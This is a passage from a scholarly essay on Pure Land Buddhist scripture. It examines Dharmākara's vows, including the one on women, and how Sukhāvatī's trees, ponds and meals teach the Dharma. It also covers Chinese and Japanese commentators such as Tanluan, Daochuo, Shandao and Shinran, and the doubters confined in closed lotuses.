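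Akṣobhya also dies, after naming a successor. He cremates himself with fire from his own body, and his teaching lasts for several hundred thousand kalpas until people lose interest in it. Dharmākara avoids this problem with his thirteenth vow, that his lifespan as a buddha will have no limit.

Nattier sees the bodhisattva path in the older scripture as a vocation for a few, rather like the monastic life among Catholics. The *Larger Sutra* treats it as suitable for everyone, which meant its demands had to be either reduced or postponed to a later life. Dharmākara's design does both, since people need to do little before they reach Sukhāvatī and do their training there. He has also done much of the work himself over innumerable kalpas, and this is what Pure Land Buddhists rely on when they speak of other-power.

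### Women and the thirty-fifth vow

Women live in Abhirati and give birth without pain. In the Tibetan version, when a man looks at a woman with desire, his desire subsides at once and he enters deep meditation, while she conceives without being touched.

The earliest *Larger Sutra* is harsher. In its second vow, Dharmākara declares that his land will have no women, that women who wish to come will turn into men, and that everyone will be born from a lotus in a pool. Xiao notes that this makes the eleventh vow odd, because Dharmākara promises there that the inhabitants will never have lustful thoughts about women. Xiao doubts that the second vow comes from the Indian original. But the *Karuṇāpuṇḍarīka*, another Mahāyāna scripture, also combines the absence of women with birth from a lotus, so the translator is unlikely to have invented the combination from nothing.

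The forty-eight vows contain no such ban, and vow 18 covers all sentient beings. Vow 35 does remain. It applies to women in other worlds who hear Amitābha's name, rejoice in faith, resolve to reach awakening, and wish to give up being women. After death, they will never be reborn as women.

The objection to this vow is that it treats a female body as an affliction, like deafness or a birth in hell. No vow frees men from being male. The vow also does nothing about the laws and customs that made women's lives hard, which would be a better target if hardship were the concern.

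One reply is that the vow is an offer, which a woman who does not wish to change can ignore. The wording that Inagaki and Stewart translate supports this, since the wish is one of the conditions. Bodhiruci's wording supports it much less, because there women become weary of the female body *upon hearing* the name, as though the weariness were one of the benefits.

Another reply is that being a man or a woman no longer means anything in Sukhāvatī, because under vow 4 people there do not differ in appearance. But vow 21 gives everyone there the thirty-two marks of a great being, which in the usual list include a penis hidden in a sheath, so the form they share is male.

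Hōnen gave the vow its most sympathetic defence in a commentary on the *Larger Sutra*, where he asked why women needed a vow of their own when the eighteenth already includes them. He answered that women had so often heard that their sex disqualified them, and had been turned away from so many holy places in Japan, that they would not believe a promise that did not name them. This is a persuasive account of what the vow meant to Japanese women, but it does not defend the belief that had discouraged them, which the vow takes for granted. If the worry was about lust, Abhirati has a simpler solution, which is to reduce men's desire.

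## Life in Sukhāvatī: how the surroundings teach

Under the vows, the land itself is the main thing that keeps people moving towards nirvana. Śākyamuni explains how this works as he describes the trees, ponds, breezes and meals to Ānanda in turn. For most of them, he explains both how they feel and how they affect the mind.

### Trees and breezes

Jewelled trees stand all over the land in evenly spaced rows. In Inagaki and Stewart's translation, one kind has gold roots, a silver trunk, beryl branches, crystal twigs, coral leaves, ruby flowers and agate fruit. The next has silver roots and a beryl trunk, and the jewels keep shifting in this way until each has appeared in every position. When the wind blows through the trees, they make music in the five-note scale. Śākyamuni says that music is ten million koṭis of times better in each higher realm, up to the sixth heaven, and that one sound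 from these trees is far better than anything played there. He adds that all the music in the land is the sound of the Dharma.

In the *Smaller Sukhāvatīvyūha*, which 84000's *The Display of the Pure Land of Sukhāvatī* (2011) translates from the Tibetan, wind moves rows of palm trees and nets of chimes, and people who hear them begin to recollect the Buddha, the Dharma and the Saṅgha, the community of practitioners. Early Buddhists practised the same recollections as a meditation, calling to mind the good qualities of each. The sound therefore works like a monastery bell, reminding hearers of something they already know. The pleasures of Sukhāvatī bring the teaching to mind, whereas Sakka forgot it while he was enjoying himself, and Moggallāna had to shake the palace to remind him.

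Amitābha's tree is the counterpart of the one under which Śākyamuni awakened. It is four million li high, roughly five times the distance from the Earth to the Moon, and vow 28 provides that even bodhisattvas with little merit can see it. Śākyamuni says that people who hear the tree, see its colours, smell its perfume, taste its flavours, perceive its light or simply think about it gain a deep insight into things and can no longer fall back. Gods and humans who see it also gain "insight into the non-arising of all dharmas". Here "dharmas" means things in general, and the insight is that nothing ever comes into being as an independent entity, since everything depends on causes and conditions. Several of the Chinese writers discussed below treat this insight as the main reason for going to Sukhāvatī.

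The breeze is never too hot, too cold, too fast or too slow. The passions stop arising in anyone who smells the fragrances it spreads. Anyone it touches feels the pleasure of a monk in the samādhi of extinction, a very deep absorption in which perception and feeling cease. In an early discourse (Majjhima Nikāya 59), the Buddha ranks this state above all other pleasures even though nothing is felt in it, explaining that he does not limit happiness to pleasant feelings. The comparison also fits vow 39, which makes a monk's happiness the standard.

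Six times a day the breeze covers the ground with flowers, sorted by colour. A foot sinks four inches into them, and they spring back when it lifts. Once they have served their purpose, the earth opens and they disappear. Śākyamuni mentions no effect on the mind here, so some of the land's comforts are apparently not meant to teach.

### Water

The bathing ponds range from ten to a hundred thousand yojanas in length, breadth and depth (a yojana is several miles). If a bather wishes, the water rises to his ankles, knees, waist or neck, or pours over his whole body, and then goes down again. It is as warm or cool as he likes. It comforts the body and washes away the mind's defilements.

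The ripples also make sounds, and each person hears the ones he wants. Śākyamuni's examples begin with "Buddha", "Dharma" and "Sangha", followed by "tranquility", "emptiness and no-self", "great compassion", the bodhisattva's perfections and the special powers of a Buddha. The last is the sprinkling of nectar on a bodhisattva's head, a consecration near the end of the path. A newcomer and an advanced bodhisattva could bathe in the same pond and each hear something suited to him. Whoever listens feels immeasurable joy, comes into accord with "purity, absence of desires, extinction, and reality", and never hears even the names of the three lower births.

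The gods of the Yāma heaven wake to songs about the Dharma but forget them at the river. People in Sukhāvatī hear the teaching even at the river, so they cannot leave it behind in this way.

### Birds, and a Buddha who lectures

In the *Smaller Sukhāvatīvyūha*, swans, cranes and peacocks gather three times each day and three times each night to sing about the powers, the strengths and the branches of enlightenment. These are old lists of qualities that a practitioner develops. The powers are faith, energy, mindfulness, concentration and wisdom, the strengths are the same five once they are unshakable, and the seven branches run from mindfulness to equanimity. People who hear the birds turn their minds to the Buddha, the Dharma and the Saṅgha.

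Birds are a problem in a land with no animal births, and Śākyamuni raises it himself. He tells his disciple Śāriputra not to suppose that these are beings reborn as animals, because Amitābha created them to spread the sound of the Dharma. (He also says that the ponds are full enough for crows to drink from. This is probably a stock phrase for a brimming pond, and he does not explain the crows.)

Amitābha also teaches in person, preaching in a jewelled hall where the whole audience understands him and rejoices. Countless Buddhas appear in the light of the lotuses and teach people in other worlds. The inhabitants take offerings to innumerable Buddhas elsewhere and return before their meal.

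### Meals that nobody eats

At mealtimes, jewelled plates appear, filled with whatever food and drink people want. People see and smell the food without eating it, yet they feel that they have eaten and are satisfied without becoming attached to the taste. The plates then vanish until the next meal. In Vasubandhu's history of our own continent, human decline began when the first inhabitants grew attached to the taste of food, an attachment that meals in Sukhāvatī prevent.

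Tanluan's *Commentary on the Treatise on Rebirth in the Pure Land* (translated 2023) partly explains why there are meals in Sukhāvatī. Tanluan was a sixth-century Chinese monk whom later Pure Land Buddhists counted as a founder, and tradition ascribes the treatise to Vasubandhu. Tanluan thinks that great bodhisattvas in Sukhāvatī live on meditation alone, and that the dishes appear for gods and humans who still need food. He says Dharmākara wanted this arrangement because he had seen lands where people robbed birds' nests to prepare feasts, and had seen poor parents hang up bags of sand and tell their starving children that it was rice.

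### As comfortable as the sixth heaven

Śākyamuni tells Ānanda that the palaces, clothes, food, flowers and incense of Sukhāvatī are like those of the sixth heaven, but that the inhabitants' bodies are much better than those of its gods. He explains that a beggar looks wretched beside a king, the king beside a universal monarch, the monarch beside Sakka, and Sakka beside the ruler of the sixth heaven, who looks at least a thousand million koṭis of times inferior to anyone in Sukhāvatī.

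Tanluan adds that Dharmākara noticed that gold and jade please the eye but are uncomfortable to wear. The jewels in Sukhāvatī are therefore soft, so what looks beautiful also feels pleasant. Anyone defending Sukhāvatī as a place to practise therefore cannot argue that it is austere.

Yet the usual Chinese view puts the land outside the Three Realms. *A Short Essay on the Pure Land*, traditionally ascribed to Tanluan, gives reasons taken from an older treatise. Nobody in Sukhāvatī feels desire, so it is not in the desire realm. It has ground, so it is not in the form realm. Things there have shape, so it is not in the formless realm. On this account, Sukhāvatī has the comforts of the highest desire heaven without the desire, and critics have doubted that this is possible.

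### Five reasons why nobody falls back

The *Ten Doubts about the Pure Land*, a Chinese work in question-and-answer form, takes up the risk of falling back. In the sixth question, as Pruden translates it in *The Ching-t'u Shih-i-lun*, the questioner asks about ordinary people in whom false views and the three poisons (greed, hatred and delusion) constantly arise. Even if they are born in Sukhāvatī, how can they reach non-retrogression and escape the Three Realms? The reply gives five causes:

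1. The power of Amitābha's compassionate vow embraces them.
2. His light always shines on them, so their resolve to awaken keeps growing.
3. The water-birds, the trees and the wind all proclaim suffering and emptiness, and those who hear them always keep the Buddha, the Dharma and the Saṅgha in mind.
4. Their companions are all bodhisattvas. They meet no demons or evil influences, and the three poisons are absent from their own minds.
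5. They live as long as the Buddhas and bodhisattvas do.

Long life helps only people whom the other causes already keep on the path, by giving them as much time as they need. Gods also live long, but they mostly waste that time.

Appealing to the absence of the three poisons comes close to assuming what the author has to explain, because the questioner wants to know why the poisons would stop arising in people who had them until they died. It is also unclear how completely they are gone, since the author first describes the defilements as "absolutely finished" and then says only that they do not arise, however many aeons go by. A brahmā's hatred does not arise for aeons either, but it comes back when he is reborn in a lower realm. For someone who never has to leave Sukhāvatī, it may be enough that the defilements do not arise, but a bodhisattva who returns to an impure world to help others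 surely needs them to be gone for good.

The claim that all the companions are bodhisattvas also fits poorly with the *Larger Sutra*, in which Amitābha has countless disciples who aim at arhatship. Tanluan had already faced a similar difficulty in the treatise he was explaining. He compares these disciples to oranges sold in shops north of the Yangtze, where they do not grow. In his account, Sukhāvatī does not produce people who want only to become arhats, but some arrive from elsewhere, and Amitābha then inspires them to aim at Buddhahood.

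Tradition ascribes the *Ten Doubts* to Zhiyi (538–597), the founder of the Tiantai school of Chinese Buddhism, and Shen Shi'an's more recent translation, *The Treatise On Ten Doubts About Pure Land* (2014), still credits him under his title Zhizhe. Pruden summarises the very strong case against this attribution. In 1207 the Japanese monk Shōshin objected to the pedestrian style and pointed out that the author quotes two sources translated after Zhiyi's death. The text also draws on the travel record of the pilgrim Xuanzang, who was not born until 603.

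The scholar Satō Tetsuei found no trace of Zhiyi's thought in the *Ten Doubts*. He showed that seven of its ten answers are closely related to a work by the monk Daochuo (562–645), and that the author also used the writings of Huaigan, whose last recorded date is 695. The first mention of the text, by another monk, dates from 774, so someone must have written it between 695 and 774, probably in the first half of the eighth century. The five causes therefore lack Zhiyi's authority, but this doesn't weaken the reasoning behind them.

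### Does the pleasure breed attachment?

Daochuo's *Collection on the Land of Peace and Joy* (translated 2024) contains an earlier and more direct attack on the comfort of Sukhāvatī. Unnamed critics argue that because the Pure Land contains nothing but joy, many of its inhabitants will become attached to pleasure, which will hinder their practice. They ask why anyone should want to be born there. Other Buddhists make much the same complaint about the heavens.

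Daochuo replies that since people call it the Pure Land, it has no impurities. Attachment to pleasure is a form of greed, which is an impurity, so it cannot exist there. He then cites the *Larger Sutra* three times to show that the inhabitants come and go without emotional attachment, that vow 10 rules out attachment even to their own bodies, and that they have no thought of partiality.

The critics predict that people will become greedy in such a place. Daochuo's argument from the name is that if they did, the place would not deserve to be called pure. That is true, but it does not show that Sukhāvatī deserves the name. The quotations are a stronger answer, because anyone who accepts that Dharmākara's vows have come true has to accept that the inhabitants have no such attachment, whatever one would expect of people surrounded by luxury. But the quotations do not explain how this comes about.

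The description of the land provides a better reply. In the standard Buddhist analysis, craving arises from feeling, and several features of Sukhāvatī are supposed to break that connection. The meal satisfies people without making them fond of the taste, the fragrance stops the passions, and the water washes defilements away. Daochuo himself makes a similar argument elsewhere when he says that the music of Tuṣita is only for the gods' enjoyment, whereas the streams, birds and trees of Sukhāvatī teach the Dharma.

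Tanluan distinguishes three kinds of joy. External pleasure comes from the five senses, and inner delight comes from the first three absorptions. Dharma-joy comes from wisdom and grows out of love for the Buddha's good qualities. The first two correspond roughly to the pleasures of the desire heavens and the form realm. Tanluan assigns the third to Sukhāvatī, where he says even touch produces it. In this world, stroking *kācilindika*, a soft Indian grass, gives a defiled pleasure, but stroking the soft jewels of Sukhāvatī produces Dharma-joy. If he is right, the critics have misjudged the kind of pleasure Sukhāvatī offers. However, his only explanation for why a soft surface should produce wisdom there and only comfort here is that pure deeds made the jewels but not the grass.

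Tanluan also says that the gods and humans in Sukhāvatī may be called pure although they are not truly pure yet. A newly ordained man is likewise called a monk, which by one traditional explanation means a killer of the passions, before he has overcome any of them. Both receive their names early because they are certain to earn them. This weakens Daochuo's argument from the name, since people in the Pure Land might still have some greed to get rid of.

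A further worry is that the inhabitants may learn nothing from being cured. If a scent on the wind stops somebody's greed, he has given nothing up, and he begins to resemble the people of Uttarakuru, who Vasubandhu said had no real virtue because they had never renounced anything. The likeliest answer is that the land also teaches, which Uttarakuru does not. The fragrance calms people and the meals content them, while the trees and the water teach them about emptiness, and this insight should make the cure permanent.

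### Wanting the land only for its pleasures

Someone might also want to go to Sukhāvatī for the wrong reason. Tanluan's biographers tell a story that bears on this, though Pruden's introduction to the *Short Essay* doubts its ending. Tanluan fell gravely ill while writing a commentary, recovered, and went south to learn the art of prolonging life from a Daoist master, who gave him ten scrolls on the subject. On the way home he met the Indian translator Bodhiruci and told him what he had achieved. Bodhiruci replied that nobody in China had yet found true long life, and handed him the *Contemplation Sutra*. Tanluan burned the scrolls. (Pruden suspects that later Pure Land Buddhists invented the meeting to separate their founder from Daoism. Tanluan criticises Bodhiruci's choice of words in his *Commentary*, which a grateful pupil would hardly have done.)

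Tanluan did not think that people could go to Sukhāvatī simply to enjoy themselves. He notes that in the *Larger Sutra* all three grades of people born there, even those who can do few good deeds, have resolved to attain the highest enlightenment. This resolve is the wish to become a Buddha, which is the wish to save other beings, and here that means wanting to bring them to the Pure Land too. Someone who hears about the endless pleasures and wants to be born there only to enjoy them, without making the resolve, "will probably not attain that rebirth". "Probably" is the English translator's word, and the Chinese can also be translated as "will not".

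If Tanluan is right, the critics whom Daochuo answered have less to worry about, because the people most likely to become attached to Sukhāvatī are never born there. But Tanluan's rule is stricter than vow 18, in which Dharmākara does not ask for the resolve. The Japanese monk Hōnen later concluded that people could be born there without it, which offended another monk, Myōe, so much that he wrote a book against him.

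The rule is also surprisingly strict by Tanluan's own standards, since he is lenient towards people who misunderstand birth in the Pure Land. Someone of the lowest grade believes that he is a real being who will undergo a real birth, which is a mistake on Mahāyāna principles. Tanluan says that Amitābha's name will bring him there all the same, and compares his case to a fire lit on ice, which melts the ice and is put out by the water. In the same way, the mistaken wish for a birth carries him to a place where the mistake disappears.

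Tanluan treats a wish for pleasure differently from confusion, apparently because a confused person may still care about others, while someone who wants only his own enjoyment is already moving away from enlightenment. Yet practice might remove a wish for pleasure too, since the Buddha let Nanda practise for the sake of five hundred nymphs and relied on the practice to cure him of wanting them.

### Does anyone still practise there?

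Most of the *Larger Sutra* reads like an account of people in training. The inhabitants of Sukhāvatī meditate, study, and seek the Dharma without tiring. Some are further along than others, with bodhisattvas of lesser ability gaining two insights and more able ones gaining innumerable merits. Vow 11 makes the inhabitants certain of nirvana, which suggests that they have not yet reached it.

Tanluan compares their progress to a visitor's arrival at a great house. There are five gates, each corresponding to a practice that the person began in this life:

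| Gate | Practice | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| The approach | Bowing to Amitābha | The newcomer reaches the land and draws near to enlightenment |
| The great assembly | Praising him and reciting his name | The newcomer joins Amitābha's followers |
| The residence | Single-minded wish for birth, leading to calm | The resident settles down to practise in peace |
| The room | Contemplating the land's splendours | The resident practises insight and tastes the joys of the Dharma |
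| The playground in the garden and woods | Dedicating merit to others | The resident goes back among suffering beings to help them |

The "garden" in the last row is saṃsāra and the "woods" are the passions. Bodhisattvas play there in the sense that helping people has become as easy for them as hunting deer is for a lion. Practitioners work in this garden, unlike the sensual gardens of heaven, where beings forgot about practice.

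Tanluan expects the training to be quick and largely unforced. He compares the inhabitants to an archer who shoots arrow after arrow and does not need reminding to string his bow. They may not have to pass through the ten traditional stages of a bodhisattva's career one by one, since Śākyamuni taught that sequence for the people of our continent. To make such rapid progress believable, he describes a tree called Very Strong, which grows underground for a hundred years and then shoots up a thousand feet a day, though people who have seen only pine trees will naturally doubt it.

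Sukhāvatī also protects advanced practitioners. At the seventh stage, a bodhisattva sees no Buddhahood to seek and no beings to save, and he may be tempted to enter extinction alone. Elsewhere, buddhas have to persuade him not to. Tanluan says that in Sukhāvatī, seeing Amitābha removes this danger.

Shandao, who studied under Daochuo, understood the land differently. In one of his hymns he calls it the realm of nirvana, which is unconditioned: no causes produce it and it cannot decay. He infers that people are unlikely to get there by doing assorted good deeds, and that the Buddha therefore singled out calling Amitābha's name. The *Larger Sutra* gives him some support, since Śākyamuni describes the land there as "like the realm of unconditioned nirvana". (The Chinese for "like" could also mean "next to", which would support Shandao less.) Śākyamuni adds that the inhabitants all have one form,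 with bodies "of naturalness, emptiness, and infinity", and that "gods" and "humans" are only names borrowed from other worlds.

Dharmākara made the land through aeons of practice and finished it about ten kalpas ago, so it seems conditioned. Tanluan had already answered this objection. He counts twenty-nine splendours in the land, its Buddha and its bodhisattvas, and says that they all reduce to the formless truth that a Buddha realises. The splendours express this truth in shapes that people can perceive, and the two are neither identical nor separable. On this view, someone who looks at a jewelled tree in Sukhāvatī is seeing nirvana in visible form. Shandao could therefore go on teaching people to visualise the ponds and trees, as the *Contemplation Sutra* instructs.

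Shinran (1173–1263), a pupil of Hōnen, went furthest. He taught that a person reaches non-retrogression in this life, the moment true faith arises, and becomes a Buddha on being born in the Pure Land at death. He taught that even this faith comes from Amitābha. In the usual translation of one passage in the *Larger Sutra*, people are born in the land when they rejoice in faith and dedicate their own merit to being born there. In the version from Shinran's chapter on faith at Shingan's Portal, Amitābha gives the merit, and people are mindful of him "through his sincere transference of merit to them". In another verse that Shinran quotes in the *Collected Works of Shinran*, people who hear the name and aspire to birth attain non-retrogression, which comes about "of itself".

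Shinran taught that people with true faith become Buddhas in the real Pure Land. Buddhas do not need birds to remind them of the path, so he had to explain whom the birds, ponds and trees are for. He assigns the land described in the *Contemplation Sutra* to a lower class of "transformed" lands, which receive people who still rely partly on their own efforts. This class also includes the Realm of Sloth and Pride, a pleasant country where travellers bound for Amitābha's land stop and go no further, and the palace where the *Larger Sutra* confines people who doubted. Those who become Buddhas in the real Pure Land return at once to help others, as in Tanluan's last gate.

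This is hard to defend as an interpretation of the *Larger Sutra*. Śākyamuni describes different levels of attainment among the people there, and says that its bodhisattvas will ultimately reach the stage where they have one more life before becoming Buddhas, which suggests that they are not Buddhas yet. But it is a better answer to Daochuo's critics than his own, since a Buddha cannot become attached to pleasure. The comfort could tempt only the people in the transformed lands, though Shinran thought that most people who practised in the hope of a Pure Land would end up there.

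## The closed lotus: comfort in Sukhāvatī without teaching

Some people reach Sukhāvatī but do not receive its teaching. Towards the end of the *Larger Sutra*, Amitābha lights up all the worlds so that Śākyamuni's audience can see the land. Śākyamuni asks Ānanda whether he has seen people flying in jewelled palaces to visit other Buddhas, and whether he has seen that some inhabitants are in an "embryonic state". Ānanda has seen both. In Inagaki and Stewart's translation, he says that the people in the embryonic state live in palaces a hundred or five hundred yojanas high and enjoy the same pleasures as the gods of the Thirty-Three.

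Maitreya asks why they are there. Śākyamuni replies that they did good deeds and hoped to be born in the land, but doubted the Buddha's wisdom. For five hundred years they cannot see Amitābha, hear him teach, or meet his bodhisattvas and disciples. People who trusted that wisdom appear at once, sitting cross-legged on lotus flowers, with the same bodies and wisdom as the bodhisattvas already there.

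### A palace inside a flower

In Max Müller's translation of the Sanskrit *Larger Sukhavati-Vyuha* (IntraText), the doubters live inside the calyx of a lotus and have "ideas of palaces and gardens". In Bodhiruci's Chinese version, the *Assembly of the Immeasurable Life Tathāgata*, the people in the lotus likewise think it is like a garden or palace. On this reading, the palace is how the inside of a closed flower seems to the person in it. In the standard Chinese version, the doubters simply live in palaces, and Śākyamuni mentions the lotus buds later.

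Both Bodhiruci's translation and the IntraText version compare the doubters to gods of the Thirty-Three or of the Yāma heaven. Maitreya has just told Śākyamuni that the land's other inhabitants are hardly different from gods of the sixth heaven, which is higher. The doubters therefore seem to have less comfort as well as no teaching, but Śākyamuni does not mention the lesser comfort when he lists what they are missing.

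Śākyamuni does not say whose years he is counting. If they are human years, the doubters' whole stay would equal five days in the Heaven of the Thirty-Three. He still considers the loss enormous. In the Sanskrit version, he explains that a person could have honoured many hundred thousand nayutas of koṭis of Buddhas in that time.

The *Short Essay* ascribed to Tanluan calls this kind of birth "birth from a womb", because the place is dark and the person in it is not yet fully formed, though no physical womb is involved. It also uses the name "the remote area", which recalls the outlying provinces in the Buddha's list of eight inopportune births. The essay treats birth in the lotus and birth in an outlying province as equivalent while they last, but does not count the lotus among the eight, since everyone in it eventually sees the Buddha. The distinction is fair, because although people born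 in an outlying province also leave it when they die, they have no assurance of a better rebirth.

### The prince in the golden chain

Śākyamuni explains the doubters' state of mind with a simile. A universal monarch has a room with jewels, couches and silk banners, where he puts princes who have offended him. A prince there wears gold chains, but has the same food, clothes, flowers, incense and music as the monarch. Śākyamuni asks whether the prince would enjoy living there. Maitreya says the prince would not, and would look for someone powerful to help him escape.

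The IntraText version splits the question into two. Śākyamuni first asks whether the prince's enjoyment would be great, and Maitreya says yes. He then asks whether the prince would taste any of it or feel any satisfaction, and Maitreya says no, he "would only wish for deliverance". This clears up an apparent contradiction in the standard Chinese version, where the doubters have the pleasures of the Thirty-Three yet do not enjoy living there. The pleasures are available to the doubters but give them no satisfaction.

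Sakka and his gods are delighted with the same pleasures. The most likely reason for the difference is that few gods ever wanted to meet a Buddha, while the doubters spent their human lives doing good in the hope of reaching Amitābha and know that they have not quite reached him.

The passage is therefore good evidence that luxury is not the land's main benefit in this scripture, since five hundred years in a heavenly palace is the penalty for doubt.

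The simile fits this lesson imperfectly because the prince shows no interest in religion. He wants to leave because he is in chains, and presumably still would if a monk came to preach to him every day. Śākyamuni says the doubters are unhappy for a different reason, because they cannot see the Buddha, the Dharma and the Saṅgha, make offerings, or build up virtue, which is "distressing to them." Bodhiruci combines the two reasons in his version, where the doubters have no joy because they cannot get out and practise. In the *Short Essay*, a questioner asks what people in the lotus think about, and the answer is that they count it as suffering not to see the Three Treasures.

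Two other stories help distinguish a lack of teaching from a lack of freedom. The *Contemplation Sutra* opens with King Bimbisāra, whose son has imprisoned him in a room behind seven walls. Queen Vaidehī smuggles in flour paste and grape juice, the monk Moggallāna flies in daily to give him the precepts, and another monk preaches to him. After three weeks he looks peaceful and contented. Later, rays of light from the Buddha's mouth reach his head, and he becomes a non-returner without leaving his cell.

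Travellers in the Realm of Sloth and Pride, by contrast, are not confined. According to a scripture that Shinran quotes (translated by Inagaki in *An unabridged translation with thematic captions of the Kyogyoshinsho*), they grow so attached to the realm that hardly one in many millions moves on to Amitābha's land. Huaigan blames their weak resolve.

Bimbisāra progresses in captivity because he has the teaching, while the travellers stop in a pleasant place that they are free to leave. So the lack of teaching is the main thing holding the doubters back. But a person suffers from that lack only if he wants the teaching, and the travellers have evidently stopped wanting it. Perhaps the prince is a good comparison after all, if Śākyamuni means only that luxury does not console someone who badly wants something else.

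The doubters' distress may also help free them. In the standard Chinese version, they can leave as soon as they see their fault and deeply repent. No teacher inside the lotus points the fault out, so their discomfort is the most obvious thing that could make them look for it. A contented god has no such discomfort to prompt him. The other accounts are less favourable to the doubters. In the *Short Essay*, people recognise their fault only when the five hundred years are over. In Bodhiruci's version, they come out when their past faults are exhausted, but are so confused that they cannot tell up from down.

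### Nine grades of birth

People in the *Contemplation Sutra* also wait inside closed lotuses, but mostly because of how they have behaved. Śākyamuni divides those born in Sukhāvatī into nine grades, and the time before the flower opens is longest for the worst offenders:

| Grade | Who is born there | Wait | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compassionate people who keep the precepts, and those who chant the Mahāyāna scriptures or practise mindfulness | None | Insight into non-arising, and a prediction of Buddhahood from every Buddha |
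| 2 | People whom the deepest teachings do not dismay | One night | Non-retrogression after seven days; insight into non-arising after one small kalpa |
| 3 | People who accept karma and resolve to become Buddhas | A day and a night | A clear sight of Amitābha within about three weeks; the bodhisattva's "stage of joy" after three small kalpas |
| 4 | People who keep the five precepts and other rules | Brief | Arhatship at once |
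| 5 | People who keep a set of precepts for at least a day and a night | Seven days | Stream-entry; arhatship after half a kalpa |
| 6 | Dutiful and kind people who hear about the land as they are dying | Seven days before they meet a teacher | Stream-entry; arhatship after one small kalpa |
| 7 | People who do much evil without remorse, but do not slander the Mahāyāna scriptures | Seven weeks | The resolve to become a Buddha; the first bodhisattva stage after ten small kalpas |
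| 8 | People who break their precepts, steal from monks, or preach with impure motives | Six kalpas | The resolve |
| 9 | People who have committed the five grave offences | Twelve great kalpas | The resolve |

(For the sixth grade, Śākyamuni does not mention a lotus.)

The waits grow slowly up to the seventh grade, then jump from seven weeks to six kalpas. People in the last three grades make the resolve only after the flower opens, when Avalokiteśvara and Mahāsthāmaprāpta, the two bodhisattvas who attend Amitābha, teach them. A murderer therefore waits twelve great kalpas before making a resolve that people in the third grade made before they died. Such a late resolve fits badly with Tanluan's view that only people who have already made it can be born in Sukhāvatī.

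In the *Larger Sutra*, Amitābha became a Buddha about ten kalpas ago, so by these numbers someone of the ninth grade who arrived on the first day would still be inside the flower.

The nine grades do not measure progress on a single scale. People in the fourth grade become arhats immediately, while those in the seventh take ten small kalpas to reach the first stage of the bodhisattva path, which is much longer than the path to arhatship.

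Meditators could rehearse the opening of the flower through the twelfth visualisation of the *Contemplation Sutra*, in which they imagine sitting inside a closed lotus in Sukhāvatī. The lotus opens, coloured light falls on their bodies, and they see Buddhas and bodhisattvas filling the sky and hear the water, birds and trees teaching.

### Why the wait is not a punishment

Śākyamuni mentions no suffering inside these flowers, and he explains what happened to the bad deeds that would have caused it. Each time a dying man of the ninth grade calls Amitābha's name, he cancels evil karma that would have bound him to birth and death for eighty koṭis (800 million) of kalpas. By simple addition, ten calls cancel eight billion kalpas' worth, and he waits twelve kalpas in the closed flower. In the eighth grade, the flames of hell are already closing in on the dying man when they turn into a cool breeze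 carrying flowers.

Shandao describes the state more fully in a passage quoted by Shinran. Inside the lotus, people who have committed the gravest evil cannot see the Buddha and his assembly, hear the Dharma, or travel to other Buddhas' lands with offerings. Apart from these three obstructions they feel no pain, and are like a monk enjoying the bliss of the third absorption. Shandao asks whether this is not better than endless kalpas of torment in Avīci. The lotus is plainly better, though the stay there may be longer. Another authority in the same chapter puts the punishment for a grave offence at one great kalpa in Avīci, a twelfth of the time in the lotus.

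Shandao uses the same argument to reconcile the *Contemplation Sutra*, which admits people of the ninth grade, with vow 18, which excludes them along with those who slander the Dharma. He explains the exclusion as a deterrent for people who have not yet committed these offenses. Those who have already committed them, including slanderers, can still be born in Sukhāvatī, but must spend many kalpas in the bud.

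He is happier in his lotus than the doubters are in their palace, and his state resembles that of the gods in the form realm, who become intoxicated with concentration. He first called on Amitābha as he was dying, so he has had little time to look forward to seeing him, which may be why Shandao sees him as content while Śākyamuni sees the doubters as prisoners. The Way of Jodo Shinshu's *Shozomatsu Wasan 69*, a modern commentary on one of Shinran's hymns, describes the offenders' condition as arrested spiritual growth without suffering. Unlike a god's bliss, this condition ends with the person meeting a teacher.

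### Doubt as an offence

Śākyamuni points out that the people in the palace believed that evil deeds are punished and good ones rewarded, and that they acted on this belief. Their mistake was to doubt that a Buddha's wisdom could do more than this. The *Short Essay* suggests that they thought of karma as a pair of scales, on which the heavier side should drop first, and so doubted that ten thoughts of Amitābha could outweigh a lifetime of evil.

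He answers with comparisons. A hundred men pile up firewood for a hundred years, and a flame the size of a bean burns it all in half a day. A crippled man covers a thousand li in a day on someone else's boat. A thousand men cannot break a rope that a child with a sword cuts in an instant. These examples show that a small cause can have a large effect, and the boat also illustrates other-power. But a doubter would still have to take on trust that calling a Buddha's name is a cause of this kind.

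Shandao wanted that trust to be unshakable. In his commentary, *The section on the main teaching distracted good fascicle 4*, he compares the nine grades on eleven points, including how quickly the flower opens. He also tells practitioners how to answer people who say that sinners cannot reach Sukhāvatī. Even if Buddhas filled the universe and declared Śākyamuni's promise false, Shandao says, practitioners should not doubt it for a moment, because all Buddhas have the same knowledge and would never contradict one another. This argument makes faith immune to any testimony, even that of Buddhas, although the faith itself rests on a Buddha's testimony.

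Shinran gave the passage about the palace the most emphasis, in twenty-three hymns about the offence of doubting the Buddha's wisdom. In the translation in the *Collected Works of Shinran*, he repeatedly mentions the prison of seven jewels, the golden chains and the five hundred years. He explains that the chains are gold because the prisoner is a prince.

He also broadens the category of doubters to include everyone who does good deeds or calls Amitābha's name while relying on their own effort, because anyone who fully trusted Amitābha would not think the effort necessary. Part of their loss is that they are "wholly incapable of benefiting sentient beings" while they are inside. In one hymn he says that they "suffer all forms of adversity", which is harsher than the *Larger Sutra*, where they receive no ill treatment even for a moment.

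The standard Chinese version partly supports Shinran's reading, because its doubters trust in the rewards of virtue. Bodhiruci's version supports it much less, because his doubters lack faith in *their own* roots of virtue, while those who appear on open flowers have it. In the Sanskrit, too, the people who never doubt believe in their own store of merit as well as in the Buddha's knowledge. Shinran quoted Bodhiruci's passage in his main work, but he taught that relying on one's own merit was the fault.

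The Way of Jodo Shinshu's *Shozomatsu Wasan 78* notes that the hymns grow increasingly strident, a tone Shinran otherwise uses only in some letters to his son Zenran. The threat is puzzling because Shinran held that faith is Amitābha's gift, and nobody can obtain a gift by being frightened. But in the hymn he asks readers to recognise how serious the offence is, repent, and entrust themselves to the Buddha's wisdom, not to produce faith by an effort of will. His note after the last hymn says that he wrote them to make people aware of the offence. The doubters in the palace free themselves in much the same way, and Shinran's readers could do so before they died.

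## Tuṣita: a heaven with a future Buddha in it

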